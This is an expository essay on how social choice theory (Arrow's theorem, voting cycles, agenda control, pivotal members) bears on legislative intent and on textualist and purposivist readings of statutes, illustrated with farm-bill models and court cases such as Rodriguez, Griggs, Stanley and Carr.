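Small costs can also stop one of McKelvey's chains. Lupia and McCubbins place three members' ideals at (−2, 0), (0, 2) and (2, 0) on the map, with the existing law at (0, 0). Without costs, three votes move the law to (0.6, −3.7), which all three members like less than the existing law. But the first change brings the law only about 0.1 units closer to the ideals of the two members who support it. A cost slightly above 0.1 would outweigh that gain, so the chain would not start.

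The cost must exceed about 0.59 to protect the existing law from every possible bill. Any two members can do no better than meet halfway between their ideal points, which brings each of them from 2 units away to about 1.41, a gain of about 0.59. A smaller ordinary cost can suffice if members are uncertain about the true cost. If they fear a one-in-ten chance that it will be fifty times higher, an ordinary cost of 0.1 becomes an expected cost of 0.59, which is just enough.

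Lupia and McCubbins conclude that members in such a position share at least one intent, to leave the law as it is, because they all agree that change isn't worthwhile. Their model doesn't support this. No two members can agree on a change, but that doesn't mean they agree there should be none. C, who has no costs, would welcome any bill within 40 units of his ideal, and even A would accept one within 10.

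The effort needed to change a law also protects whichever law is in force. If that effort outweighs what the farm blocs could gain, the amended bill (A), the original bill (B) or no bill (Q) will survive if it is already in place. A judge can infer from a law's survival that nobody found it worthwhile to assemble a majority against it, but not that a majority preferred it to the alternatives. Besides, she usually has a statute to interpret because Congress changed the law.

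Uncertainty about what a bill will do can produce a Condorcet winner for her to find. Suppose nobody knows how the cap on farm payments would work, and every bloc is cautious enough to move the amended bill to last place. The small-farm and large-farm blocs then both rank the options B, Q, A, and the savings bloc ranks them Q, B, A. The original bill beats both of the others, so it is the Condorcet winner. Lupia and McCubbins use the same pattern of rankings to show that uncertainty can end a cycle.

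But it can also start a cycle. If the savings bloc ranks the options Q, B, A because the cap is expensive to administer, the original bill, B, wins. If the bloc then fears that an uncapped subsidy will run far over budget, it may move B to the bottom, and the cycle returns. Realistic assumptions weaken the claim that majority rule is always unstable, but they don't guarantee that a majority has one favourite.

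### Preferring and intending

In *Arrow's Theorem and Legislative Intent* (Campbell Law Review, 2024), Nevin Johnson attacks the assumption that intent is a combination of preferences. Johnson thinks many defenders of legislative intent try to show that cycles are rare or harmless and miss the main flaw in the argument from Arrow, which is that preferences aren't intentions.

A preference compares options, while an intention settles what to do. Someone can prefer Rome to Paris without intending to visit either. It would be incoherent for her to intend to spend the same week in both cities.

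When the chamber passes the original farm bill, it decides that farmers will receive a subsidy without a cap, even though 290 members would have preferred a cap. Majority preferences cycle, but this doesn't make the decision incoherent, because the statute doesn't both impose a cap and omit it.

This removes one reason to deny that legislatures have intentions, but it doesn't show that they have them. Whether they do depends on what it takes for a group to intend anything. Tan's *Defending Aggregated Legislative Intent* argues for the simplest account, on which the legislature intends whatever enough of its members intend. Everyone who votes for the original bill may intend that wheat farmers get money, even if they disagree about the cap. On this account, the cycle wouldn't prevent anyone from finding that intent.

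A sceptic can reply that the bill passed only because of the order of the votes, but people also make choices that depend on the order of their options. Someone looking for a flat may see one each day and take the first she likes. If the agent had shown her the flats in a different order, she would live somewhere else, but she still decided to rent this one, and her lease is binding.

*Misreading Law, Misreading Democracy* makes a similar point about Congress, dismissing the opposing view as "cheap intent skepticism". Groups act and make decisions, and looking for their intent means looking for the meaning of those decisions. Courts also make decisions as groups. In *Yates*, five justices agreed that the fisherman should win but only four joined the opinion explaining why, and nobody concluded from this that the Court hadn't decided his case.

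The comparison with the flat is less helpful when a new question comes up. A tenant who is asked whether she wants a parking space can think about it and answer. If the members' preferences form a cycle, asking them again doesn't settle anything, because some majority would want to replace whichever answer they gave. When Congress has made a decision, judges have a good reason to apply it, but that doesn't help them fill a gap, which is the problem Easterbrook was writing about.

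### What would the legislature have decided?

One way to fill a gap in a statute is to ask what the legislature would have decided if the question had come up. Posner's imaginative reconstruction is a version of this counterfactual test. Johnson rejects the argument that legislative intent is incoherent, but accepts that Arrow's theorem creates a serious problem for the most popular forms of the test.

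Suppose a statute subsidises "farms" and caps the payment to "any one agricultural holding". Years later, some fish farm owners apply for the money. No legislator had thought about fish farms. A judge could hold that a fish farm is both a farm and a holding, so it gets a capped payment (A), that it is a farm but not a holding, so it gets an uncapped payment (B), or that it isn't a farm, so it gets nothing (Q).

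Suppose she also knows that the three blocs would have ranked these results as they ranked the versions of the farm bill, and she asks what Congress would have done. Any of the three results could have won, depending on the order of the votes and on whether members looked ahead, so knowing everyone's preferences doesn't rule any of them out.

If the judge assumed that Congress would have followed its usual order and that members would have looked ahead, she would arrive at an uncapped payment, though 290 members would have preferred a capped one. That answer depends as much on the order of the votes as on anyone's opinion of fish farms. It would also be wrong if a committee had kept the question from coming to a vote.

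The same difficulty can arise without a cycle. In the earlier example of take-it-or-leave-it offers, members would settle on 50 million dollars if they could amend the proposal freely, but the agenda setter would get 80 million if they couldn't. The question of what the legislature would have decided therefore has two answers, even though 50 million beats every other amount in a head-to-head vote.

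Evidence that cycles are rare therefore does not undermine Easterbrook's point about unresolved questions, because it requires only that the result would have depended on a procedure that never took place. Shepsle's claim is more vulnerable to that evidence, because it assumes that there is often no collectively best alternative.

The counterfactual test still works in some cases. If the savings bloc had ranked the results Q, B, A, an uncapped payment would win regardless of the order of the votes or whether members voted strategically. A judge could then ignore the agenda, as long as she was confident that all three options would have come to a vote. Johnson believes a revised test can take account of Arrow. Any such test would have to specify a procedure or be limited to questions on which one answer wins under every plausible procedure.

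### Does a powerful agenda setter make prediction easier?

Schwartz and colleagues think Easterbrook drew the wrong lesson from agenda control. If one person or a small group controls the agenda, a judge only has to predict what they would do, which is easier than predicting what hundreds of members would do. The take-it-or-leave-it example supports this view. If the judge knows what the agenda setter and the median member want, she can work out that the result would be 80 million.

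But this is a prediction about the agenda setter's proposal, and a majority would still have preferred 50 million. The judge needs a reason to treat the agenda setter as speaking for everyone before calling the result the legislature's intent. Members might have given her that role, or they might have been unable to bypass her.

Schwartz and colleagues also explain how judges could learn from legislative history. Producing a detailed committee report or holding a long debate takes effort, so it signals that Congress cares about the subject and may overturn a court decision it dislikes. They suggest that the process of producing this history can matter more than its content. The signal works only if overturning a decision is harder for Congress than producing the record. Otherwise, it would be easier for Congress to wait for a bad decision and then reverse it.

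However, their model doesn't answer Easterbrook's argument, because it assumes that the Court knows much of what he thought a court couldn't know. The model has one chamber and one issue, and the Court already knows which policy the pivotal member of Congress likes best. It is unsure only how much she cares and how difficult a reversal would be. For the fish farms, the judge has to find out which policy Congress would have chosen, and she can't learn that from a thick committee report on wheat.

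Easterbrook (1994), by then a federal judge, gave more ordinary reasons to distrust judges' readings of these records. Judges have little time for each case, and they hear in the debates what they prefer to hear. But he called these problems "cautions rather than bars" to using legislative history. His claim is much weaker than the claim that a legislature has no intent, and it would apply equally to a single lawmaker's diary.

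### Would a known intent bind a judge?

Easterbrook has also argued that intent would be irrelevant even if judges could discover it, because the Constitution provides for the enactment of texts, not intents. This argument doesn't depend on cycles, agenda setters or logrolling. It doesn't follow from them either, because showing that an intent is hard to find wouldn't show that a judge should ignore one she had found. *Textualism’s Theoretical Bankruptcy* (2020) opens by attacking the claim that intent is incoherent and should therefore be irrelevant. Even if that attack succeeds, a textualist can still make the constitutional argument.

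If every member of both chambers and the President had signed a letter on the day the farm statute passed, stating that fish farms were to receive a capped payment, there would be no doubt about what they intended. A judge who sees herself as the legislature's faithful agent would have a strong reason to follow the letter. Easterbrook would object that the letter never went through the lawmaking procedure, even though everyone whose agreement that procedure requires had signed it. Social choice theory can't settle this dispute, because the two judges would agree on what the members wanted.

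## Which way of reading statutes does the argument support?

A judge who accepts that Congress had no intent about fish farms must still decide whether their owners get paid. Textualists' answer draws on public choice, which studies politics with the tools of economics.

Easterbrook proposed a rule for such cases in his 1983 article. A court should apply a statute only to questions the legislature anticipated and expressly resolved, unless the statute plainly gives courts the power to develop the law. Any other question falls outside what he called the statute's domain, and the judge must look for an answer elsewhere, perhaps in a contract, another statute or the common law (the rules judges have built up case by case).

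The Sherman Act of 1890 is a standard example of a statute that gives courts this power. It bans contracts "in restraint of trade" without listing them, and judges have been working out which ones it covers ever since. *Standard Textualism* quotes a 1990 dissent in which Easterbrook called the choice between precise rules and flexible standards "a decision already made by legislation". On this view, a judge who treats a precise rule as a flexible standard overrides that choice.

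*Statutes' Domains and Judges' Prerogatives* raises a question about the rule: why should someone who will lose either way care whether the court finds the statute inapplicable or interprets it against her? One answer is that other laws may still help her. Suppose a state also subsidises fish farming. If the federal statute simply doesn't cover fish farms, it leaves the state programme in place. If a judge reads it as a decision that fish farms should not be subsidised, someone could argue that it overrides the state programme.

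Easterbrook's case against collective intent was only part of his support for the rule. He also pointed out that legislatures have limited time and that bills not passed by the end of the term die. Judges who fill gaps as the old legislature would have done in effect give it extra sessions after the voters have replaced it. This objection would apply even if a judge knew exactly what the members would have decided.

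The rule still favors one side over the other. It denies the fish farmers any money, although 290 members in the earlier example would have preferred an uncapped payment to none. The result can also depend on how a judge divides up the question. If she thinks the word "farms" plainly includes fish farms and only the cap is in doubt, the cap falls outside the statute's domain and the fish farmers get an uncapped payment.

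### The price of getting a bill passed

Manning is concerned with statutes that do address a question, but awkwardly. A clause may do less than its purpose seems to require, or contain an exception that nobody can explain. Someone who could have blocked the bill may have agreed to it only because of that limit or exception, so a purposivist judge who removes it may give the bill's supporters something they couldn't get from Congress. The judge who read the airport clause to allow a second runway made this mistake.

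In the lecture *Are We All Textualists Now?*, federal trial judge Kovner (2026) explains why textualists conclude that only a statute's words reliably show what bargain the legislature made. She quotes Manning's point that the compromises needed to pass a statute may make it less effective at achieving its main goal.

This argument requires only that people who can block a bill want different things, as many in Congress do, so it applies even without a cycle. But an odd clause can come from careless drafting as well as from a hard bargain, and a judge often can't tell which produced it. If she follows the words exactly, she may be preserving a mistake rather than protecting a bargain. Congress can correct a mistake, but the correction would have to get past everyone who can block a bill.

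Textualists often quote a sentence from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Rodriguez v. United States* (1987). Police arrested Gloria Rodriguez for selling cocaine and, while she was free awaiting trial, arrested her again for selling heroin. She pleaded guilty to both charges. A 1984 law required at least two extra years in prison for anyone who committed a felony while on release. But an older law, the Probation Act, let judges suspend a sentence and impose probation instead, and the judge did so.

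The appeal court held that the 1984 law had taken away his power to do so. It relied on committee reports that described the sentence as mandatory and on the law's broad purposes, which included reducing crime by people on release and limiting judges' discretion over sentences.

The Supreme Court reversed this decision. The 1984 law didn't mention the power to suspend sentences. The two laws were also compatible, since a judge could impose the two years and then suspend them. Congress had also shown that it knew how to remove the power. A Senate report had pointed out that judges would be able to suspend the minimum sentence under another provision, section 924(c), and had recommended changing this. Congress rewrote section 924(c) and several other provisions accordingly, but not the one that applied to Rodriguez.

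The Court objected most strongly to the argument from broad purposes. It explained that "no legislation pursues its purposes at all costs" and that deciding what to sacrifice for a goal is the essence of legislative choice. A judge who assumes that whatever advances the main goal must be the law therefore "frustrates rather than effectuates legislative intent". Textualists like to quote that sentence, but the opinion it comes from used a committee report to establish what Congress intended.

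The Court quoted the sentence again in *American Express v. Italian Colors Restaurant* (2013). Merchants accused American Express of breaking antitrust law, but their contracts required each merchant to bring its claim alone, in private arbitration. The expert evidence needed to prove the claim would cost at least several hundred thousand dollars, and no merchant could recover more than $38,549. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the majority, enforced the contracts because the antitrust laws don't guarantee everyone an affordable way to bring a claim. Kagan argued in dissent that a monopolist could now use its power to make its customers sign away any practical remedy.

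The sentence is less convincing here than it was in Rodriguez's case, where the changes to other provisions were evidence of how far Congress had gone. Scalia noted that the antitrust statutes don't mention class actions, in which many people sue together, but Congress passed those statutes decades before the modern class action existed. A judge who knows that a law doesn't pursue its purpose at all costs still doesn't know which costs Congress accepted.

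### What should a judge do with a deal?

Other scholars also treated legislation as a bargain but drew different conclusions. Posner (1982), in *Economics, Politics, and the Reading of Statutes and the Constitution*, observed that economists had begun to explain the causes and effects of legislation, but that nobody had explored what this meant for judges. On one economic theory, organised groups give legislators votes and campaign money in return for laws that benefit the groups at the public's expense. Posner considered whether a judge who is the legislature's faithful agent should simply enforce such deals, as she would a contract she thought unwise.

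Jonathan Macey, another legal scholar, proposed almost the opposite in 1986. Interest groups rarely ask for a law that openly takes money from the public, so their deals usually come with a public-spirited justification. Macey wanted courts to read unclear text to serve the statute's stated purpose. A group that wanted more would have to get its benefit written plainly into the law, where opponents and voters could see it. If the legislature passed such a law, courts would enforce it.

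Suppose a statute's stated purpose is to protect family farms, and it caps the payment to "any one agricultural holding". A company owns ten farms, and its lobbyists made sure the statute left "holding" undefined. A judge who enforced the deal would allow the company ten payments, while a judge who followed Macey would allow only one. A textualist would ask how a reasonable reader understands "holding" and might reach either result.

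To enforce the deal, a judge needs evidence of what the lobbyists obtained, and they have good reason not to write it down. Macey's judge needs only the published justification, but she may mistake an honest compromise for a hidden deal. The members who wanted to protect family farms may have had to accept payments to companies to pass anything. If so, she gives those members more than they won.

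Purposivists argue that bargaining leaves gaps, and that judges can't fill them without some idea of what the statute is for. Kovner describes a suitable case, *Mellouli v. Lynch* (2015), which she argued for the government and lost. Federal law allowed the government to deport a noncitizen convicted under a state law "relating to" a drug that federal law also controlled. Mellouli had been convicted under a Kansas drug law. Kansas controlled 306 drugs, nine of which weren't on the federal list.

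In an opinion that even Scalia joined, the Supreme Court held that this conviction didn't count. It relied on how the authorities had handled such cases, and on its concern that a broad reading might cover even some gun offences. Kovner argues that the Court called this "context" but was really reasoning about purpose. The statute's words didn't show whether Congress cared more about deporting everyone whose offence involved a federally controlled drug, or about sparing people whose drugs only the state controlled.

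Easterbrook's rule could have produced the same result without any guess about purpose, since Congress hadn't expressly resolved Mellouli's case. But some gaps have no convenient default. If a statute gives a fixed sum to "the district with the larger harbour" without specifying whether area or traffic counts, a judge who gives the money to neither district defeats Congress's decision that one of them should get it.

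### The text came through the same agenda

If the order of the votes can determine which farm bill passes, it can also determine which words a textualist reads. If that makes the intent of Congress arbitrary, it makes the text arbitrary too.

Textualists reply with Easterbrook's constitutional argument that the text is binding, however arbitrary the process was, because only the text passed the required votes. This is a good reply, but it doesn't depend on social choice theory. It also doesn't help a judge choose between two readings that both fit the words, since Congress approved the same words either way.

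In such cases, textualists rely on canons, which are rules of thumb for reading legal language. Scalia and Bryan Garner approved 57 of them in a book on textualist method. In *The Absence of Method in Statutory Interpretation*, Easterbrook (2017) concedes that these canons don't amount to an algorithm, because Scalia and Garner repeatedly warn that a canon isn't definitive and that context matters.

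Courts with several judges can also cycle. Easterbrook himself argued in 1982 that Arrow's theorem applies to the Supreme Court, so critics shouldn't expect nine justices to be perfectly consistent. Suppose three groups of three justices rank the possible results for fish farms as the farm blocs did. Whatever the Court decides, six justices would have preferred another result. This can happen whether the justices are arguing about the statute's purpose or the ordinary meaning of "farm", so cycles don't favour either method.

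The law professors Daniel Farber and Philip Frickey took a middle position in *Law and Public Choice* (1991). They thought sceptics had read too much into the theorems, because committees, party leaders and members' own convictions make Congress more orderly than it is in the models. They also accepted that interest groups have real influence. They thought judges should treat legislative history as useful but fallible evidence.

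The studies of real legislatures mostly support Farber and Frickey's claim that cycles are rare. Their confidence in committees is harder to share, because a committee can create stability by keeping popular alternatives from coming to a vote. Its report is then better evidence of what the committee wanted than of what the chamber wanted.

### Where the Supreme Court stands

Kagan said in 2015 that "we're all textualists now". She took this back in a 2022 dissent, complaining that the Court was textualist "only when being so suits it". Kovner agrees that the justices start with the text and often stop there, but she finds that they also reason from purpose, usually calling it something else. She thinks they go beyond the narrow use of purpose that Scalia allowed.

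In *Pulsifer v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court interpreted a law that spared some drug offenders a mandatory minimum sentence. An offender qualified if he "does not have" A, B "and" C, each a kind of criminal record. Kagan, writing for the majority, held that any one of them disqualified him, partly because this reading separated serious offenders from less serious ones. Justice Neil Gorsuch argued in dissent that an offender was disqualified only if he had all three. His main argument was textual, but he began by recounting how Congress had set out to reduce the prison population. Each side accused the other of relying on purpose. Both purposes are plausible, and Congress may have been balancing them.

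The dispute became sharper in *Stanley v. City of Sanford* (2025). Karyn Stanley became a firefighter in Sanford, Florida, in 1999. The city offered health insurance until age 65 to people who retired after 25 years of service or because of a disability, but it later cut this to 24 months for most of those who retired early because of a disability. Stanley, who had Parkinson's disease, had to retire after about 20 years.

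She sued under the Americans with Disabilities Act, which bans employers from discriminating against a "qualified individual", meaning someone who can do the essential tasks of a job that she "holds or desires". *Americans with Disabilities Act* (2025), a case note in the *Harvard Law Review*, explains that Gorsuch's majority opinion relied on the present tense of these verbs to conclude that the Act doesn't cover a retiree who neither holds nor wants a job.

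Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson dissented. She thought the phrase was meant to protect employers from having to employ people who couldn't do the work, so it didn't exclude retirees complaining about their benefits. She found support in the Act's history and its purpose of ending discrimination. Above the Law's *Neil Gorsuch Starts Some Supreme Court Drama Ketanji Brown Jackson Ends It* (2025) reproduces the exchange between the two justices. Gorsuch wrote that Stanley and Jackson had turned to purpose because they found "pure textualism" "insufficiently pliable to secure the result they seek". Jackson replied in a footnote that textualism was "incessantly malleable". She argued that judges who ignore what Congress was trying to achieve can more easily pass off their own preferences as the meaning of the text. Justice Sonia Sotomayor joined much of the dissent, but not this footnote.

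Manning's argument doesn't settle the case. The words "qualified individual" may well have been the concession that won employers' support, but both readings give employers something. Gorsuch's keeps retirees from suing over what happens after they leave, while Jackson's protects employers only from having to employ people who can't do the job. A judge would have to know what the employers had bargained for to choose between the readings on this basis.

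Jackson was alone again in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (February 2026). Six justices held that a 1977 law allowing the President to "regulate" imports in an emergency didn't let him impose tariffs. Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson thought the ordinary tools of interpretation were enough to show this, and Jackson also relied on House and Senate reports.

Chief Justice John Roberts, Gorsuch and Justice Amy Coney Barrett added that Congress must clearly authorise such an important transfer of power. They based this requirement partly on "a practical understanding of legislative intent". Like Hart and Sacks's presumption, that understanding concerns what a sensible Congress would do rather than what its members had in mind. All six justices reached the same result, so the choice of method didn't change it.

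The U.S. Supreme Court's *Rutherford v. United States* (2026), decided in May, is closer to *Rodriguez* and involves the same section 924(c). Congress had shortened the sentences that some gun offenders faced but hadn't made the change retroactive. The Court held that the change couldn't make a prisoner eligible for compassionate release, either alone or together with other factors. Barrett wrote for the majority that the "statutory text and structure" made this clear (quoted in Virginia Lawyers Weekly, 2026). A judge who looked only at the goal of shorter sentences might have overlooked the limit Congress had put on the change and decided the other way.

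### A parliament that tells judges to follow purpose

Since 1981, Australia's Acts Interpretation Act has directed courts to favour readings of federal statutes that promote their purpose. Since 2011, it has required the reading that would best achieve a statute's purpose, whether or not the statute states that purpose. The Act also lets judges consult parliamentary records in some circumstances. Parliament passed the Act by the required votes, so even an Australian judge who cares only about enacted text must look for a statute's purpose.

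An Australian government normally has a majority in the House of Representatives, so the purpose a minister gives for a bill is more likely to have the chamber's support than one given by a sponsor in Congress. But the government often has to bargain for votes in the Senate, so its bills can be compromises too.

In *Carr v Western Australia* (2007), the High Court of Australia considered a state law on recorded confessions. Police had recorded a robbery suspect's admissions in a station lock-up without his knowledge, and the Court had to decide whether this was an "interview" that the prosecution could use. Another Western Australian law requires judges to prefer readings that promote a statute's purpose.

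Chief Justice Murray Gleeson warned that this might be little help when a provision balances competing interests. "Legislation rarely pursues a single purpose at all costs," he wrote, and stating the purpose is unlikely to resolve a doubt about how far the legislature went. The Court held that the prosecution could use the recording. Gleeson's reasoning would probably have helped Gloria Rodriguez as well, even though Australian judges have to consider a statute's purpose.

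## Can intent be found in the members whose votes were needed?

Positive political theory suggests that a judge can find legislative intent without combining the preferences of several hundred legislators, which sceptics had asked how anyone could do. Rodriguez (1994), in *The Positive Political Dimensions of Regulatory Reform*, quotes a definition of the field as "non-normative, rational-choice theories of political institutions". Such theories explain what politicians do by what they want and the rules they work under, without judging whether the results are good. On this approach, a statute records a bargain, and its intent is whatever the people who could have blocked the bill agreed to.

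### Who can block a bill

Suppose the only issue is how strictly to regulate pollution. A chamber has 100 members, one at each position from 1 (least strict) to 100 (strictest). Every member prefers whichever policy is closer to her own position, and a bill needs 60 votes.

Suppose 100 members are numbered by how strict they want a law to be, from 1 for the loosest to 100 for the strictest, and changing the law takes 60 votes. Tightening it requires member 41's vote and loosening it requires member 60's, so these two are the pivotal members. If the law is at 50, it can't change, because only 50 members want it stricter and only 49 want it looser. The same is true anywhere from 41 to 60, because member 41 opposes making the law stricter and member 60 opposes making it looser. Political scientists call this range the gridlock interval.

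Adding a president at 30 gives the model a veto player, someone who normally has to agree before the law can change. The chamber can override his veto with 67 votes. He will veto any bill that tightens a law already at 30 or above, and an override needs member 34's vote. Without a president, the chamber could have tightened a law at 36, but now it cannot. The gridlock interval now runs from 34 to 60. Keith Krehbiel, one of the critics of Riker's account of the Powell amendment, developed this kind of model in *Pivotal Politics* (1998).

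Pivotal members also affect what a bill contains. Suppose the law is at 30 and the sponsor of a new bill is at 70. Without a presidential veto, she needs member 41, who is 11 away from the existing law and will accept anything up to 52. With a veto, she needs member 34, who will accept nothing above 38. If the final wording could mean either 38 or 52, the sponsor has a reason to tell the chamber that it means 52. A judge who believes her would give the sponsor a law that the president would have vetoed and that the chamber couldn't have passed over his veto.

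As with the take-it-or-leave-it offers described earlier, the pivotal member's vote shows how far the bargain could have gone, not what she wanted.

### Whom to believe

The best-known method for finding such bargains comes from *Legislative Intent: The Use of Positive Political Theory in Statutory Interpretation* (1994) by McNollgast, the joint pen name of Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast. They compare a statute to a contract. The parties to a contract also want different things, and a company can sign one even if its shareholders disagree. When a dispute arises, a court looks at what the company's chief negotiators said, not at what a particular shareholder may have thought.

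The judge first has to work out who the negotiators were. McNollgast count as pivotal both the moderates whose votes a bill needs on the floor and anyone who controls a "veto gate", a point in the procedure where one person or group can stop a bill. Committee chairs, party leaders and the president all qualify. The full chamber can overrule a chair, but that takes time and effort, so the chair's wishes still matter. Members who opposed the bill in the key votes don't count as pivotal, even if they voted for it at the end.

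The judge then has to decide which statements to trust. McNollgast call a statement cheap talk if the speaker would lose nothing by misleading people. Their favourite example, taken from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, is a speech that Representative Heckler inserted into the Congressional Record. In it she admitted that she was "not really speaking these words" and was typing them in her office. McNollgast also discount minority reports and the statements presidents issue when signing bills.

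The majority appoints a floor manager to steer a bill through debate. Colleagues rely on her answers when deciding how to vote. If she misleads them, they may not trust her with another bill.

McNollgast illustrate the value of such an answer with a clause that has four possible readings. From the text alone, a judge gives reading A a 40 per cent chance of being right and B, C and D 20 per cent each. She then finds somebody in the record supporting each one. A member added A to the record after the vote, an opponent of the bill gave B as his reason for voting no, and another member gave C to explain why his constituents liked the bill. Only D comes from the floor manager. McNollgast suppose that floor managers answer correctly nine times out of ten. The last column applies the same formula to a less reliable manager:

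| Reading | Before the answer | Manager right 90% of the time | Manager right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 15% | 36% |
| B | 20% | 8% | 18% |
| C | 20% | 8% | 18% |
| D | 20% | 69% | 27% |

The judge should switch from A to D if the manager is reliable, but stay with A if the manager is the less reliable one. So a judge can learn from a contradictory record, but she needs some idea of how often floor managers tell the truth, which she can rarely check.

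McNollgast also consider a case in which the House manager supports C and the Senate manager supports D. They think the most likely explanation, with a probability of 81 per cent, is that both answered truthfully and nobody noticed the disagreement. A sceptic would say that there was no shared intent to find in that case.

### Two environmental laws

McNollgast applied their method to two court decisions that environmentalists welcomed, and concluded that only one was faithful to the bargain.

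The Clean Air Act of 1970 began with a declaration that its purpose was to "protect and enhance" the nation's air. Later sections required the Environmental Protection Agency to set national standards strict enough to prevent harm, and left it to the states whether to set stricter ones. In *Sierra Club v. Ruckelshaus* (1972), Judge John Pratt had to decide whether a region with very clean air could let that air get dirtier as long as it still met the national standards. Relying on the opening declaration, he ruled that states had to prevent significant deterioration.

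According to McNollgast, ardent environmentalists wrote that declaration before the bill had a majority. To get one, they had to win over legislators from undeveloped regions with clean air, who accepted strict emission limits for new plants but wanted room for economic growth. Pratt therefore gave the environmentalists something they had traded away. Congress never reversed his ruling, but this proves little, since House members who had wanted the rule all along could block a repeal.

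Some of Pratt's evidence was cheap talk, such as what committee members said at hearings two years after the Act passed. His best evidence was a Senate committee report. McNollgast object that he left out a passage allowing air quality to deteriorate where "there is no available alternative". But that passage lets the air get worse only as a last resort, which is closer to Pratt's reading than to the view that meeting the national standard is enough. McNollgast are more convincing about who made the bargain than about its exact terms.

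They approve of *Calvert Cliffs* (1971), a decision about the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969, which requires federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of their actions. The Atomic Energy Commission had told the boards that held hearings on nuclear plants to ignore environmental issues unless somebody raised them. Judge Skelly Wright held that the boards had to consider these issues even when nobody raised them.

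Senator Henry Jackson's original bill required agencies to make an environmental "finding". Senator Edmund Muskie worried about its effect on a separate water pollution law. They settled the dispute by replacing the "finding" with a "detailed statement" of environmental effects, and the Senate instructed its negotiators with the House to keep this change. Wright quoted the two senators' discussion of the compromise. By itself, that discussion might have been empty talk, but the Senate had voted for the change they were describing, and Jackson was reporting to his colleagues on the Senate's behalf.

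### The votes that ended the filibuster

Jackson was the bill's main author in the Senate as well as its representative. Rodriguez and Weingast (2003), in *The Positive Political Theory of Legislative History*, warn that courts rely too much on people like him. Authors are usually ardent supporters, who like to describe a bill broadly and play down the concessions they made to pass it, while moderates tend to emphasise them.

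Rodriguez and Weingast studied the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which southern Democrats tried to stop with a filibuster. Ending the filibuster took 67 votes. The Senate had 67 Democrats, but 20 were southerners who opposed the bill, so its supporters needed at least 20 of the 33 Republicans. These pivotal Republicans were moderate only in that they were undecided. The median Republican was more conservative than every northern Democrat.

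Everett Dirksen, the Republican leader, negotiated changes with Hubert Humphrey, the Democrat in charge of the bill. The Dirksen Center, a research centre named after him, notes that the two men and their staffs met regularly through the winter and spring. The Senate voted 71 to 29 to end the filibuster on 10 June. Historians have disagreed about whether Dirksen's changes were innocuous or removed something substantial from the bill, and a judge who wants to enforce the bargain has to know which view is right.

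The answer matters for *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The company required applicants for its better jobs to have a high-school diploma and pass two aptitude tests, which excluded far more Black workers than white ones. The Supreme Court held that a requirement with this effect could be illegal if it wasn't related to the job, even if the employer didn't intend to discriminate. Morenoff, a critic of the ruling, complains in *Title VII's Classification Bar* (2026) that the Court cited only one provision of the employment title in support, in a footnote without explanation.

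The Act allows professionally developed tests unless they are "designed, intended or used to discriminate". This clause came from Senator John Tower, a Republican. The Senate rejected his first version after Senator Clifford Case, a leading supporter of the bill, warned that it would protect any professionally designed test, however bad. It accepted a second version after Humphrey endorsed it. The Court relied on statements by Case and Humphrey.

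Rodriguez and Weingast think the Court overlooked section 706(g), which lets a court act against an employer who has "intentionally" broken the law. That word was one of the changes Dirksen negotiated. Humphrey told the Senate that it covered only employers who meant to discriminate, though he also said it didn't change the substance of the bill. This is strong evidence against *Griggs*, because a supporter was explaining a concession to the people who had demanded it. But the Court stressed that the clause on tests says "used" as well as "intended". Congress wrote a version of the *Griggs* rule into the statute in 1991, so the case now matters mainly as a test of method.

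An argument from pivotal members can also support a broad reading. Section 703(j), another Senate addition, says that nothing in the employment title requires employers to give preferential treatment to correct a racial imbalance. In *Weber* (1979), the Supreme Court inferred that employers could still give it voluntarily. It reasoned that legislators who disliked federal regulation of business had made employers' freedom a condition of their support. Yet in April 1964, Case and another leading supporter had warned in a memorandum that deliberately maintaining a racial balance would probably be illegal. The ardent supporters thus gave the narrower account of what employers could do, presumably to reassure undecided members.

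In a 2007 sequel, Rodriguez and Weingast argued that broad court rulings in the 1960s and 1970s had undermined deals with moderates. Their main point was that how courts read statutes can influence how legislators vote. A moderate who expects a court to ignore her conditions has less reason to support the next bill. Slocum considers the main point important in his response, *The Problematic Nature of Contractionist Statutory Interpretations* (2008).

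### Reading the record backwards

Case's memorandum predates section 703(j) by several weeks. Nourse (2012), in *A Decision Theory of Statutory Interpretation*, thinks judges could avoid many mistakes by noticing such differences in timing. She wants them to read legislative history in light of Congress's own rules. One of her principles is that later decisions about the text take precedence over earlier ones, so a judge should start with the last relevant decision and work backwards.

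One of her examples is *Green v. Bock Laundry Machine Co.* (1989). Paul Green, a prisoner on work release, lost an arm in a large dryer and sued the manufacturer. At trial, the company's lawyers told the jury about his past crimes. A federal rule of evidence let a judge exclude such information if it would unfairly harm "the defendant". Read literally, the rule would protect a company being sued but never the injured person suing it.

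The Supreme Court concluded that "the defendant" meant the defendant in a criminal case, but only after tracing the rule's history through decades of earlier drafts. The House and Senate had passed different versions, and their negotiators wrote the final one. In their report, the negotiators explained that a judge should exclude a past crime only if it might lead the jury to "convict the defendant" because of his record. A manufacturer sued over a dryer can't be convicted, so a judge who began with this report would have found the answer almost at once.

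Nourse also warns against relying on the losing side. She thinks a filibustering senator's account of a bill deserves no more authority than a dissent, which no lawyer would cite as the court's decision. When the record is huge, she says, judges should look for the part closest to the disputed words. The history of the Civil Rights Act is vast, for example, but the part about Tower's amendment fills three pages.

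Her approach has a practical advantage over McNollgast's, because a judge can find out when Congress changed a text more easily than whose vote was decisive. But it can't help when no one discussed the question at any stage. Reading backwards also gives great weight to the negotiators who wrote the final version, which the full chambers could only accept or reject.

### Asking the people who write the bills

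Gluck and Bressman directly surveyed 137 congressional staff members who draft legislation. The staff, who came from both parties and both chambers, answered 171 questions about how they work and how they expect courts to read statutes. More than half said that they rarely or never used dictionaries when drafting, although judges often consult them. The staff also valued committee reports highly, which supports McNollgast's view that judges can learn from these reports.

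Manning questions whether the staff's understanding matches Congress's. His main reply is that members chose to vote on the text and not the report, which would hold even if the two understandings matched. The survey suggests that a statute's technical wording may not reliably capture the deal its authors made. When it doesn't, more interviews won't settle whether the law is the deal or the wording.

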